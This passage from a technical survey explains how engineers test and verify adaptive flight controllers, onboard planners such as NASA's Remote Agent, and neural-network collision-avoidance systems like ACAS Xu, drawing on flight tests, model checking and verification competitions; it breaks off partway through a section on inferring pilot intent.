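Pilots had been flying aircraft with adaptive controls for years by then. Hanson and colleagues list tests on two versions of the F-94 interceptor and on the X-15 rocket plane, and describe flight research over the next half-century as sporadic. The X-15's system, Honeywell's MH-96, was simpler than the controllers above. It kept its gains as high as it could and detected when they were too high from the size of a small, continuous oscillation in the control loop.

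On 15 November 1967 Michael Adams flew the third X-15 to about 266,000 feet. An electrical disturbance during the climb degraded the control system and added to his workload. Near the peak the nose drifted away from the direction of travel. Adams did not correct the drift, and the aircraft came back into thicker air almost sideways and entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. It came out of the spin in a steep, inverted dive, and recovery still looked possible. But the control system had begun a sustained oscillation, which prevented it from reducing its pitch gain as the air grew denser. The pitching became more violent until the aircraft broke apart, killing Adams.

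The NASA and Air Force accident board attributed the loss of heading to distraction, a misread instrument and possible vertigo. Its main recommendations were a heading display in the control room and screening of X-15 pilots for susceptibility to vertigo. Adaptation didn't cause the drift or the spin, but it probably removed the last chance of surviving them, in conditions far from those in which anyone had expected it to work. An investigation therefore had to examine both the misread instrument and the MH-96's gain to explain the crash.

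### NASA's F-15 and its 23 weights

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project put a neural network into the controls of a heavily modified F-15B, and in 2006 let it learn in flight. A conventional controller used a simplified model of the aircraft to calculate which control-surface movements would produce the response the pilot wanted, and the network added a correction (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007, *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*).

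The network was small, with seven weights for pitch, six for roll and ten for yaw. For pitch, it multiplied each of seven inputs by its weight and added the results. The inputs included the pilot's command, the current error and the angle at which the wing met the air. Every 0.0125 seconds, the software changed each weight according to the error and the matching input. This is the update rule from the worked example with more terms, including an extra term that pulled the weights back towards zero.

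The engineers gave each error a dead zone, a range within which the software ignored it, so that the network wouldn't keep adapting to small errors. They flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator, recorded the errors, and set the dead zones 20% wider than those errors. They also capped the size of the network's weights.

#### Checks before flight

Larson, Burken and colleagues report in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* that, in preparing the software, the team used a Lyapunov proof to show that the tracking error and the weights would stay bounded. This result is weaker than the one for the single-parameter example, in which the error goes to zero, and it does not establish how large the bounds are in practice.

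Much of the remaining work was conventional. The team wrote requirements as "shall" statements, scripted a simulator test for each, and had both a test conductor and a witness judge the results. It also ran the same test case in the original design software, in the generated code on an ordinary computer, and on the flight hardware. The flight hardware results could never match the others exactly, because the aircraft's data bus reduced 64-bit numbers to 16 bits, so engineers had to agree on an acceptable difference.

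In one simulator session, a pilot tested the network with no failure present. The aircraft flew well, but four of the yaw weights kept growing throughout each test. They stayed well below one and had little effect, and the test passed. Passing it was reasonable for a short research flight but would be less reasonable for an airliner that flies for ten hours.

The most serious hazard was a sudden, sustained and wrong command, because the network ran on one computer with no duplicate. The team's original protection switched the network off when the aircraft exceeded a set limit, such as 6 g in the simulated pitch test. By the time it acted, the aircraft had so much momentum that the load peaked at about 10.5 g. In a similar roll test, the sideways load never reached the limit, so the protection never acted. The engineers therefore added a "floating limiter", which lets the network's command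 change at any speed within a narrow window that slowly follows the command. If the command keeps moving in one direction, it reaches the edge of the window, and the software slows it and stops the network from learning. If the command still continues in that direction, the software returns control to the conventional system. With the limiter, the load in the pitch test peaked at about 2.3 g.

To check whether the aircraft's structure could withstand a wrong command, the team simulated each manoeuvre repeatedly, inserting the command half a second later in each run. A 20-second manoeuvre therefore took 40 runs. If the predicted load exceeded 80% of the design limit, the team did not fly the manoeuvre unless a rerun with a real pilot's stick movements gave a lower figure.

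NASA also tried to measure how far the network could be trusted at a given moment. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues built a tool that treats the network's weights as uncertain and calculates a confidence interval around its output. In simulation, the interval was narrow before a failure, widened sharply when the failure occurred, and narrowed again as the pilot's inputs gave the network data to learn from. The tool could warn a crew that the network is still learning. But the aircraft may still be unpleasant or even unsafe to fly when the interval is narrow, because the interval only measures how closely the data determine the network's output.

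#### What the pilots found

The team simulated two kinds of failure. In one, the software froze the left stabilator, half of the moving tail that controls pitch and helps with roll. A pull on the stick then produced more roll than pitch. In the other, the software changed how the canards, small extra wings near the nose, responded to the airflow, which made the aircraft less stable in pitch.

Pilots scored the handling on the Cooper–Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (loss of control). Scores of 1 to 3 count as Level 1, or satisfactory, 4 to 6 as Level 2 and 7 to 9 as Level 3. According to Bomben and colleagues, the project had to show that adaptation could improve the handling of a failed aircraft by one whole level. These are the scores for holding a precise position beside another aircraft with the left stabilator frozen:

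| Where the stabilator froze | Pilot A, network off | Pilot A, network on | Pilot B, network off | Pilot B, network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal trimmed position | 5, then 3 on a later flight | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees from trim | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees from trim | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

The network made little difference for pilot A. For pilot B it made two of the three cases much worse, with a pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft and keep it rocking. The test was also less demanding than the team had hoped. Pilot A's score for the same failure improved from 5 to 3 between flights with no network at all, because the pilot had learned to cancel the unwanted roll by moving the stick diagonally. In effect, the trial compared the network with a pilot who had already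 adapted to the failure. Bomben and colleagues suggest bringing in guest pilots who have not practised on the milder failures.

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillation to a single weight, which fed roll commands into the pitch control. This weight reduced the unwanted pitching when the pilot rolled, but it also distorted the roll response. In a mathematical model of the aircraft, the roll response looked normal again when the engineers either set the weight to zero or left it unchanged and increased one of the roll weights.

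The network could have made that second change itself, but the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone even while the aircraft was rocking. The engineers had sized the dead zone to stop the network from overreacting, and it also kept the network from responding to the rocking, the one problem that needed a response. The Lyapunov proof still held, since the weights and errors stayed within bounds. It covered only tracking error, which was not what pilot B had complained about. More analysis of the network alone probably would not have found the fault, because the oscillation occurred only with a pilot in the control loop.

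Results also varied with the task. When the pilots tracked a turning target through a gun sight, Bomben and colleagues reported a greater tendency to oscillate in pitch with the network on, though pilot A found it easier to bring the sight onto the target.

The network performed best in the canard failures. In *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, Bosworth measured stability margins from flight data. For the worst canard failure flown with adaptation, the aircraft would have become unstable if the strength of the control loop had fallen by about 18% with the network off, or by about 44% with it on. Turning the network on also raised the phase margin from 17 to 46 degrees. These gains were large, although the system did not measure its stability margins or adapt to increase them.

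Gain and phase margins are defined only for a controller that isn't changing, so Bosworth calculated them with the weights frozen at their average values. The actual weights did not settle. When the pilot repeated a manoeuvre with the larger canard failure, one weight reached its limit and the strength of the control loop kept rising. As a result, the aircraft matched its reference model more closely but had less protection against high-frequency oscillation, which is the same trade-off as in the worked example. Bosworth proposes building a measurement of stability margin into the adaptation itself.

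Perhaps the most damaging finding Bomben and colleagues report is that the system needed a great deal of tuning, often by trial and error in a piloted simulator, to work across its range of flight conditions. They acknowledge that this contradicts the promise of coping with unforeseen failures. If engineers have to tune an adaptive controller against a list of simulated failures, they still don't know how it will perform outside that list, which is the same weakness that made the gain table inadequate.

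### Simpler controllers on the F/A-18

In 2009 NASA asked industry and universities what it should fly next, and one answer was something easier to verify. Hanson and colleagues adopted the principle that simpler is better, and tried to define what "simple" means for a tester. They counted the settings a designer has to tune, the inputs and outputs engineers have to analyse one by one, and the mathematical operations that need special protection, such as division by a number that might be zero.

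The team then built three controllers of increasing complexity for the F/A-18. The simplest had in effect one adaptive parameter each for pitch and roll. The next added the terms that restrain over-adaptation. The most complex also had a parameter in each axis for outside disturbances.

Schaefer, Hanson and colleagues, in *Handling Qualities of Model Reference Adaptive Controllers with Varying Complexity*, tested adaptive controllers with failures that mixed pitch and roll. In one failure, moving the stick sideways also changed the pitch command. Pilots flew about two aircraft lengths behind another jet, moved a mark on the head-up display onto its wingtip, and tried to hold it there for 10 to 15 seconds. Three pilots rated the handling with this failure. It was Level 2 with the ordinary controller and Level 1 with the most complex adaptive controller, which met the F-15 project's goal of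 a one-level improvement. Adaptive control also improved handling when the left stabilator was frozen, and performance generally improved as the controllers became more complex.

This is better evidence for adaptation than the F-15 provided, but it is narrow. Hanson and colleagues tuned the controllers only for 240 knots and 25,000 feet. The extra parameter in the most complex version was meant to absorb effects such as coupling between pitch and roll, so the leaking stick command was the kind of failure it was meant to handle. Designers also face a difficult choice, because the version that pilots liked best has the most to verify.

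Pilot ratings can miss smaller irritations. Hanson, Schaefer and Burken warn that an adaptive controller can reduce the effects of damage but still introduce annoying changes in how the aircraft flies or how its systems work, and they propose a separate scale for rating these changes. Such annoyances matter because crews who switch off an irritating system lose its protection.

Other NASA work used cheaper tests than full-size piloted flight. Campbell, Kaneshige and colleagues put seven model-reference designs into the same simulated transport aircraft and compared their sensitivity to delay, modelling errors and coupling between axes. Gregory, Gadient and Lavretsky, in *Flight Test of Composite Model Reference Adaptive Control (CMRAC) Augmentation*, flew a small-scale transport aircraft with and without adaptation. Both approaches let engineers try conditions they would not risk with a crew.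 However, Hanson and colleagues argue that full-size piloted flight can reveal problems that do not appear in simulators or small models, and pilot B's experience in the F-15 supports their argument.

### Jacklin's gaps

Jacklin reviewed 25 kinds of plan, record and evidence that DO-178B requires, and judged that only six are harder to produce for adaptive software. Those six include the requirements, the verification plan and the test cases, so the difficulty is greater than the short list suggests. Some developers had argued that existing methods could satisfy every item. Jacklin replied that anyone can write the documents, but there is no agreed way to judge whether they are good enough.

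The later evidence allows a rough verdict on each of the main gaps.

| Gap in 2008 | What happened later | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No agreed way to specify acceptable performance | Pilots rated handling in flight, but Schaefer and colleagues still had no accepted limit on pitch–roll coupling for fixed-wing aircraft | Partly closed |
| No general proof that learning converges, and quickly enough | NASA reduced the number of parameters on the F/A-18; no general method followed | Open |
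| No equivalent of gain and phase margins | Engineers can freeze the weights and calculate margins for that moment | Partly closed |
| No common simulations for comparing controllers | Campbell and colleagues compared seven designs in one simulation | Partly closed |
| No proven way to monitor the controller in flight | The F-15's floating limiter worked, with a few unwanted disengagements in aggressive flying | Closed for research flights only |
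| No example of a certification plan | Wilkinson and colleagues worked through the objectives for a hypothetical controller | Open |

Work on these gaps has not yet produced what matters most to a manufacturer, a certified civil aircraft whose approval others could copy. The lack of a precedent makes the first approval harder to get, because regulators have nothing to judge the application against.

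Jacklin also raises a problem with cross-checking adaptive controllers that flight tests have hardly addressed. Designers often protect critical software by having two different programs calculate the same answer and comparing the results. But two adaptive controllers may both return a damaged aircraft safely to level flight while producing different outputs throughout the recovery. A comparison that treats those differences as a fault would shut down two working systems.

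When engineers cannot show that a controller is reliable in every condition, Jacklin suggests that they either monitor it in flight or limit what it does so that the tests can be more specific. The autopilot of the Space Launch System, NASA's heavy rocket, takes the second approach. *Adaptive Augmenting Control Flight Characterization Experiment on an F/A-18* reports that the autopilot's adaptive part, which NASA tested on a piloted jet, only multiplies the overall gain of an otherwise ordinary control system. Unlike the F-15's network, it cannot create a new link between pitch and roll, so it would be little help with a frozen tail surface. But testers have far fewer learned settings to explore than the F-15's 23 weights.

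## Checking software that plans and decides

The adaptive controllers that NASA flew changed how an aircraft responded, but the pilot still chose where it went. A planner makes or proposes that choice. It relies mainly on a model that gives each available action's preconditions, which must hold before the action starts, and its effects, which are the changes it makes. For the casualty helicopter, "load the casualties" might have the precondition that the helicopter is at the clearing and the effect that the casualties are aboard. Given this model, a starting situation and a goal, the planner tries sequences of actions. When it can't continue a sequence, it goes back to an earlier step and tries a different action.

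Engineers have three separate things to check:

- A given plan is valid, which means that each action's preconditions hold when it starts and the goal holds at the end.
- The planner returns a valid plan for every problem it may face, including those nobody tested.
- The model matches the real aircraft, terrain and threats.

### A five-step route

Suppose the helicopter starts at a ridge with 300 kg of fuel. The goal is to reach base with the casualties aboard and at least 30 kg left. The model lists which legs the terrain hides from the radar and how much fuel each action uses. The planner proposes five steps, and a plan checker works through them in order.

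| Step | Action | Preconditions | Fuel afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fly from the ridge to the ford | At the ridge; leg hidden from radar; at least 60 kg of fuel | 240 kg |
| 2 | Fly from the ford to the clearing | At the ford; leg hidden; at least 50 kg | 190 kg |
| 3 | Load the casualties | At the clearing; at least 20 kg | 170 kg |
| 4 | Fly from the clearing to the pass | At the clearing; leg hidden; at least 70 kg | 100 kg |
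| 5 | Fly from the pass to base | At the pass; leg hidden; at least 60 kg | 40 kg |

Every precondition holds and the final state meets the goal, so the plan is valid. If the planner had swapped steps 3 and 4, the checker would have rejected the plan, because the helicopter would have been at the pass when it tried to load the casualties.

The checker does not search; it only applies five actions in order, while the planner may have tried thousands of alternatives. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) says the main reason to trust a plan checker, or "plan validator", is that it should be simple enough for people to inspect. It also presents a checker for plans whose actions take time and can overlap, with a proof that the checker correctly follows a formal definition of a valid plan. Isabelle/HOL, a separate program, checked the proof. Overlapping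 actions need extra rules. For instance, an action may not overlap with another copy of itself, so a plan cannot lower the same winch twice at once.

Suppose the model's fuel figures assume still air and an empty cabin. With the casualties aboard and a headwind, the last two legs each use 40% more fuel. The helicopter leaves the clearing with 170 kg of fuel, burns 98 kg on the way to the pass, and has 72 kg left for a leg that needs 84 kg, so it runs out before it reaches base. Running the checker again would not reveal the problem, because it uses the same fuel figures as the planner. Despite its name, a plan validator does verification, because it compares a plan with a written model. The wrong fuel figures are a validation problem, which engineers can find only by comparing the model with real flights.

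Proving that a planner never returns an invalid plan is much harder than checking a single plan, because search code tends to be large and heavily tuned for speed. Engineers can avoid most of the work of that proof by running a checker on every plan before the aircraft follows it. A mistake in the search may then leave the crew without a plan, but it won't send them along a route that breaks the model's rules.

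A checker cannot help when the planner reports that no route exists, because there is no plan to check. If the report is wrong, the crew may abandon casualties they could have reached. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) addresses this case by using software to certify that a problem has no solution, with a formal proof supporting the certification. A planner may also run out of time, as one that NASA sent into space did repeatedly in tests.

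### Remote Agent

NASA launched the Deep Space 1 probe in October 1998 to test new technology, including Remote Agent, a program that took goals from the ground instead of timed commands. Remote Agent had three main parts (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, *Remote Agent Experiment*, 2000). A planner turned the goals into a schedule, an executive carried out the schedule by running many tasks at once, and a diagnosis program used sensor readings to work out which components had failed. If the goal was to determine the probe's position, for example, the planner's model specified that the probe had to point its camera at asteroids and photograph them, so the planner added the necessary turns.

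The team knew it could not test every situation. Its most realistic simulators ran only in real time, and on one of them it completed ten tests in four weeks. It therefore did most of its testing on simpler simulators, the fastest of which ran 35 times faster than real time. The team ran 269 planner tests there and repeated them for six releases of the software. Over two years, developers and testers filed 580 problem reports, 233 of them about the planner. About 45% of those 233 concerned the planner's model, and fewer than 10% concerned its search engine.

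Many of the planner's problems were found only in the last four months, after formal testing had ended. In most of them, the planner worked correctly but could not find a plan within its time limit. The testers had assumed turning the spacecraft would take at most 20 minutes, but some turns could take more than an hour. The team had also compressed the experiment from six days to two, which removed the slack between activities. One problem depended on a particular combination of three values: the engine's scheduled start time, the opening time of the next navigation window, and the length of a turn. The automatically generated tests covered only combinations of two values, so they could not reliably find it.

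It was too late to redo the whole test programme, so the team concentrated on when the planner might have to make a new plan. A fault could force replanning at any of the 172,800 seconds in the two-day period. The engineers studied the model, identified 25 moments at which the shape of the plan would change, and ran 88 tests at and around those moments, finding two more bugs. They also estimated that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5% of possible start times, or some 14 minutes in total, and prepared a procedure in case that happened. This approach needed far fewer tests than trying every second, but it depended on the engineers having analysed the model correctly.

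### Model checking the executive

The executive was also hard to test because it ran many tasks at once, and their steps could interleave differently from one run to the next. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and a tester has little control over which one occurs.

A model checker is a program that covers all these orders. It starts from an initial state, works out every state that could come next, and continues until it finds no new states or reaches one that breaks a stated property. It saves a great deal of work by recognising states it has already visited. If the state depended only on how far each of the two tasks had got, all 184,756 orders would pass through only 121 states. When a property fails, the checker prints the steps that led to the failure.

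In 1997, while Remote Agent was still in development, NASA engineers used the SPIN model checker on part of its executive. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that the team reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model with only a few tasks. Building the model took about 12 person-weeks. Checking it took about a week, and each run lasted 20 seconds or less.

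A task that needed the camera to stay on could lock that condition, which prevented other tasks from turning the camera off. The engineers checked whether every task released its locks before it ended, and whether every task relying on a locked condition would stop if that condition failed unexpectedly. Of the five errors they found, one broke the rule about releasing locks, three broke the rule about failed conditions, and one only wasted time. The executive's developers acknowledged that testing would not have found these errors.

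One of these errors was in a task that looked for inconsistencies and then slept until something changed. Before sleeping, the task compared event counters to see whether anything had changed while it was busy. It missed any change that arrived after the comparison but before the sleep.

Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on 17 May 1999. The next morning the team noticed that it had not shut down the ion engine as planned. The spacecraft was healthy, but the executive was stuck, with two of its tasks each waiting for the other:

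| Order | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compares the counter and finds nothing new | |
| 2 | | Sends a signal, which raises the counter |
| 3 | Goes to sleep until a signal arrives | |
| 4 | | Waits for a signal from the first task |

The comparison and the sleep should have been in a critical section, which is code that other tasks cannot interrupt. A check with SPIN had found the same mistake two years earlier in another part of the executive, but programmers wrote the code that failed in flight after that check had ended. Over 300 hours of system testing had not triggered the fault. The tests did not control the order of the steps, which could vary with small differences in timing and with what else the computer was running. Checking the planner could not have prevented this failure, because the fault was in the software that carried out the plan.

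A group of NASA engineers who had not seen the diagnosis then tried to find the fault over a weekend. Some of them read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. The others built a model of those lines, and on Sunday a model checker reported the deadlock. This is weaker evidence than it looks that model checking would have caught the fault before launch, because the engineers knew that the failure involved communication between two processes, and some had recognised the 1997 mistake by eye. The model checker confirmed the engineers' suspicion about a small piece of code. Checking the whole executive would have needed a far larger model.

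The Remote Agent team quickly wrote a fix, but the Deep Space 1 project decided not to send it because nobody had tested it enough and the fault seemed unlikely to recur. A six-hour run later that week met the remaining objectives. During that run, a sensor message went missing, so Remote Agent had an incorrect record of the ion engine's state, but the error happened to do no harm.

### Checking an agent's rules

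Havelund and colleagues built their 1997 model by hand, and they acknowledge that their simplifications may have hidden other errors. If a decision program consists of explicit rules, software can instead translate those rules for the model checker. Bhattacharyya, Eskridge and colleagues applied this approach to an artificial pilot written in Soar in *Verification of Decision Procedures Modeled in Intelligent Agents*. Soar is a cognitive architecture, a general framework for building agents from a memory of the current situation and a set of if–then rules.

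The agent's job was to work through cockpit checklists. The team coded the checklists as a network of steps and used reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and reward, to find the best path through the network. The learning process turned that path into new rules, and a converter translated them so that UPPAAL, a model checker that can handle timing, could verify them. The agent was to use the new rules in operation only after they had been verified, so it would not be learning in flight.

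The team specified that the agent must start checking items by a certain step, check every item on the list, and finish within a given range of steps. UPPAAL can show that a property like "checks every item" holds in all possible runs of the model, or produce a run in which the agent skips an item.

The analysis was also meant to expose conflicts between rules. Suppose one rule requires the agent to start the fire checklist as soon as the fire warning comes on, and another requires it to finish any checklist it has started. Each rule would pass a test by itself, but if the warning comes on halfway through the landing checklist, the agent cannot obey both. A search through all combinations of conditions would find that case even if no tester had thought of it.

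Bhattacharyya and colleagues do not say how many conflicts they found, and much of what they learned was about the difficulty of translating Soar rules into UPPAAL. A Soar rule can apply to "any unchecked item", and the agent works out which item only when the rule runs. Such rules were awkward to express in UPPAAL. The team also concluded that cognitive architectures are too complex to analyse rigorously as they stand. A proof about the translated rules is therefore incomplete, because the aircraft would run the original rules on Soar's own engine, which still needs verification. Checklists are also a favourable case for verification, because they already specify what the agent should do.

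### Proofs about neural networks

A neural network has no rules to translate, but engineers can still check whether its output is allowed for every input in a given region. The region might be all situations in which another aircraft is close ahead and approaching, and the allowed outputs might be everything except "no turn needed". A proof covers every point in that region, including those that a million tests would miss.

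Many of these proofs concern networks made of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its weighted sum unchanged if the sum is positive and outputs zero otherwise, rather than passing the sum through a smooth curve. Both cases are simple linear formulas that a solver can handle easily, but which one applies is not known in advance.

A tiny network is enough to illustrate the method. It has one input *x*, between −1 and 1, and two units that calculate max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*). The output *y* is the sum of the two, and the requirement is that *y* never exceeds 1.5. The solver first makes a quick estimate. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so *y* lies between 0 and 2, which doesn't settle the question. It then splits the problem according to the state of the first unit:

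| Case | First unit | Second unit | Largest possible *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* is zero or more | *x* | 0 | 1 |
| *x* is less than zero | 0 | −*x* | 1 |

The requirement holds in both cases, so it holds for all of the infinitely many values of *x*. The quick estimate was too pessimistic because it allowed both units to output 1 at once, which no input can cause.

With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as the obstacle to larger proofs. The solver that Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced in *Reluplex* (2017) therefore splits on a unit only when it has to. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a paper on networks for images, explains that the solver allows a unit's input and output to be inconsistent, then corrects them as it goes. Many units then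 never need a split.

#### The ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues tried their solver on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises uncrewed aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers had calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the raw results of such calculations take up hundreds of gigabytes. Even a heavily reduced table for horizontal turns exceeds 2 GB, while a current flight management computer has 512 MB of memory.

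Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table. Each has 300 units, five inputs describing the positions and speeds of the two aircraft, and five outputs, one for each piece of advice ("clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right). Ten properties of these networks became the standard test for verification tools. Four apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, which makes 186 problems. Early attempts to solve them took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

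#### What the tools can handle

The ACAS Xu problems are still part of an annual competition for verification tools. In the 2026 round, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report a limit of 116 seconds for each. The other networks vary greatly in size and kind:

| Network | Adjustable parameters | Inputs the proof must cover |
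|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ranges of aircraft positions and speeds |
| Small vision transformers, which classify images | 68,000 to 76,000 | Slight changes in the brightness of every pixel |
| Collins Aerospace's estimator of a part's remaining life | 60,000 to 262,000 | Sensor readings that differ by up to 40% |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | Changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image |

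*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 sets of problems in the main track, and the 2026 competition had 24. The same tool, α,β-CROWN, won both years. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track problems, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. As in the tiny example above, it estimates the range of the output and splits the problem when the estimate is too loose, but it handles huge numbers of cases at once on a graphics processor.

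These results are good, but a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. If the region of inputs is small, most units stay in one case throughout it, so the solver rarely has to split. VGG-16 accounts for only 18 of the problems, all about changes to particular images. The transformers have two or three layers because full-sized ones would be too difficult. Even for image classifiers trained to be provably robust to small changes in the image, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 problems within 1,000 seconds each.

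Controllers that rely on cameras are also hard to verify because nobody can define the set of all images a taxiing aircraft might see. One set of problems avoids this by joining a taxiing controller to a second network that generates camera images. The region to check then has only four variables: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two that represent changes in the surroundings. The proof covers only generated images, so its relevance to a real aircraft depends on how realistic those images are.

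Verification tools also contain bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The tool in fourth place gave 94 such answers and the winner gave one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers had built it in two months using an AI coding assistant. A counterexample is easy to confirm by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists is as hard to confirm as a planner's claim that no route exists. The organisers eventually want tools to prove such claims in a form that a separate program could check.

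Rounding also casts doubt on verification results. Ladner and colleagues note that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. A network that barely meets a requirement in exact arithmetic could therefore narrowly violate it on the aircraft. Engineers can require a margin around the limit or use a tool that accounts for rounding, ideally on the flight hardware.

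### From the network to the flight

Suppose a solver proves that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is approaching head-on within 8,000 feet. Each aircraft flies at 200 feet per second, so from 8,000 feet they would meet in 20 seconds. The network could alternate between "weak left" and "weak right" every second until they met. Every output would satisfy the proven property, but the turns would cancel out and the aircraft would collide.

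A proof that the aircraft avoid each other must therefore include their motion. Engineers call this closed-loop verification, because each piece of advice changes the aircraft's position and so affects the next piece of advice. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) defines the task as finding every state the whole system could reach within a fixed time, from any permitted starting state, and proving that none is unsafe. Calculating this set exactly is rarely practical, so tools usually calculate a larger set that is certain to contain it. The system is safe if the larger set includes no collisions, but any collision it does include may be real or may come only from the approximation.

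In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) divided the possible states of the two aircraft into small cells and worked backwards from collisions, looking for earlier cells that could lead to them. When they could not prove the system safe, they made the cells smaller, until they found encounters that also ended in collisions in the original system, which does not use cells. They point out that most earlier research on these networks had examined only their individual outputs. The ACAS Xu networks had been a standard benchmark for about five years by then, yet the system did not satisfy the most important property, that the aircraft do not collide. The result applies to the early prototype and should not be extended to the later ACAS Xu standard.

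Closed-loop proofs can also succeed. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, built two simplified open-source systems, HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, and verified that both were safe. But these proofs rely on equations for how the aircraft move, so they are open to the same doubt as the helicopter's fuel figures. If an aircraft responds to advice more slowly than the equations allow, the proof no longer applies. Engineers can allow for a range of delays and turn rates, but a wider range adds reachable states and makes the proof harder. If they can't complete the proof, they can search simulated encounters for failures or add a monitor that acts in flight.

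### Safety nets

In 2026 Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center published a simpler way to guarantee that a network imitates its table. They ran the networks on every entry in the original tables and stored each entry that a network got wrong in a correction table. In use, the software looks in the correction table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry there. This combination, which they call a safety net, gives the same advice as the original table at every listed point, however inaccurate the network is, although a more accurate network needs a smaller correction table.

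They built safety nets for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS:

| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Entries in the original table | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the correction table | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

Either system would fit into the flight computer's 512 MB. Each answer takes less than a tenth of a millisecond on a desktop computer, so a complete check of the larger system takes about half an hour without a solver. The network is meant to memorise its training data, so testing it on that data is informative here. Such a test normally proves little, because a network may only have memorised the answers.

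The guarantee covers only the listed points. The HorizontalCAS table has 41 values for the direction of the other aircraft, on average 9 degrees apart, and the safety net rounds each measurement to the nearest listed point. For an aircraft 20,000 feet away, rounding the direction can misplace it sideways by nearly 1,600 feet. The original systems instead blended the values of neighbouring points, so the safety net's advice may differ from theirs between points. An earlier version by another group proved agreement over continuous regions, but only for one pair of speeds and one value of the time to closest approach.

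Both systems are also much simpler than the real ones. In HorizontalCAS, both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that each part of the full ACAS Xu table would have about 1.2 billion entries, compared with 53,792 here, and they warn against treating their figures as size estimates for a certified product. A safety net also repeats any mistake in the table, including advice that leads to a collision, so engineers still need closed-loop evidence.

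The design depends on having a complete table of correct answers. Collision avoidance has such a table because its designers reduced each encounter to a few numbers and calculated the best advice for every combination. Nobody could make one for the casualty helicopter's planner, because the terrain, threats and fuel differ on every mission. Its developers would probably gain more from a plan checker and from measuring how much fuel the helicopter burns with casualties aboard.

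## Checking whether the software has read the operator correctly

A plan checker can confirm that a route reaches its goal, but the casualty helicopter's software bases part of that goal on a guess about what the crew intends. Testers therefore have to check the guess as well.

Checking whether the software has inferred a pilot's intent correctly is harder than checking its fuel or roll-rate readings, because no instrument measures intent. A test has to compare the software's answer with another judgment, such as an expert's opinion or the pilot's own account. That judgment may also be wrong, so a poor score doesn't necessarily mean the software made a mistake, and a good score can include cases where both made the same one.

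### Working backwards from actions

Most intent-inference software contains a hierarchy, with goals at the top, then the plans that could achieve them, the tasks that make up each plan, and finally actions that a computer can record, such as moving the stick or pressing a button. When the operator does something, the software searches upwards for a plan that would explain it. Carberry (1990) uses the term "keyhole recognition" for inferring someone's plans by watching them unobtrusively. Unlike someone asking a colleague for help, a pilot in the middle of a turn is not trying to make the reason clear to the computer.

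Engineers already had human performance models, which predict how a new cockpit will affect a pilot's work. Such a model starts with a situation and derives the demands on the pilot, then a plan and a procedure, and finally the pilot's behaviour. McCoy and Boys, in *A Performance Modelling Approach to Intelligent Decision Support Systems*, proposed running such a model in reverse aboard a fighter to infer the pilot's purpose and situation from observed behaviour. Inference in this direction is less certain because one action can serve many purposes.

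Suppose the software has inferred that the pilot is following a landing procedure, but the pilot's next action doesn't belong to that procedure. McCoy and Boys allow for several explanations: the inference may be wrong, the pilot may have started a second procedure alongside the first, or the action may be an isolated task or a mistake. A warning would help if the pilot has made a mistake, but it would be one more distraction if the software has. A single action is rarely enough to tell which explanation is right, so the software has to consider more than one until it has further evidence.

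#### Plans and goals in the Pilot's Associate

McCoy and Boys were thinking of the Pilot's Associate, an American project to build an assistant for fighter pilots. *The Pilot's Associate* (1987) describes it as a network of cooperating expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human experts. The US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the project from 1986 to 1992, according to *A UAV Pilot's Associate* (2009).

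The software stored its knowledge of pilots in a plan-goal graph. Rouse and Hammer, in *Assessing the Impact of Modeling Limits on Intelligent Systems*, explain the graph with the example of a pilot who raises the landing gear. The action has four possible explanations:

- The pilot has taken off and is climbing.
- The pilot has abandoned a landing and is going around for another try.
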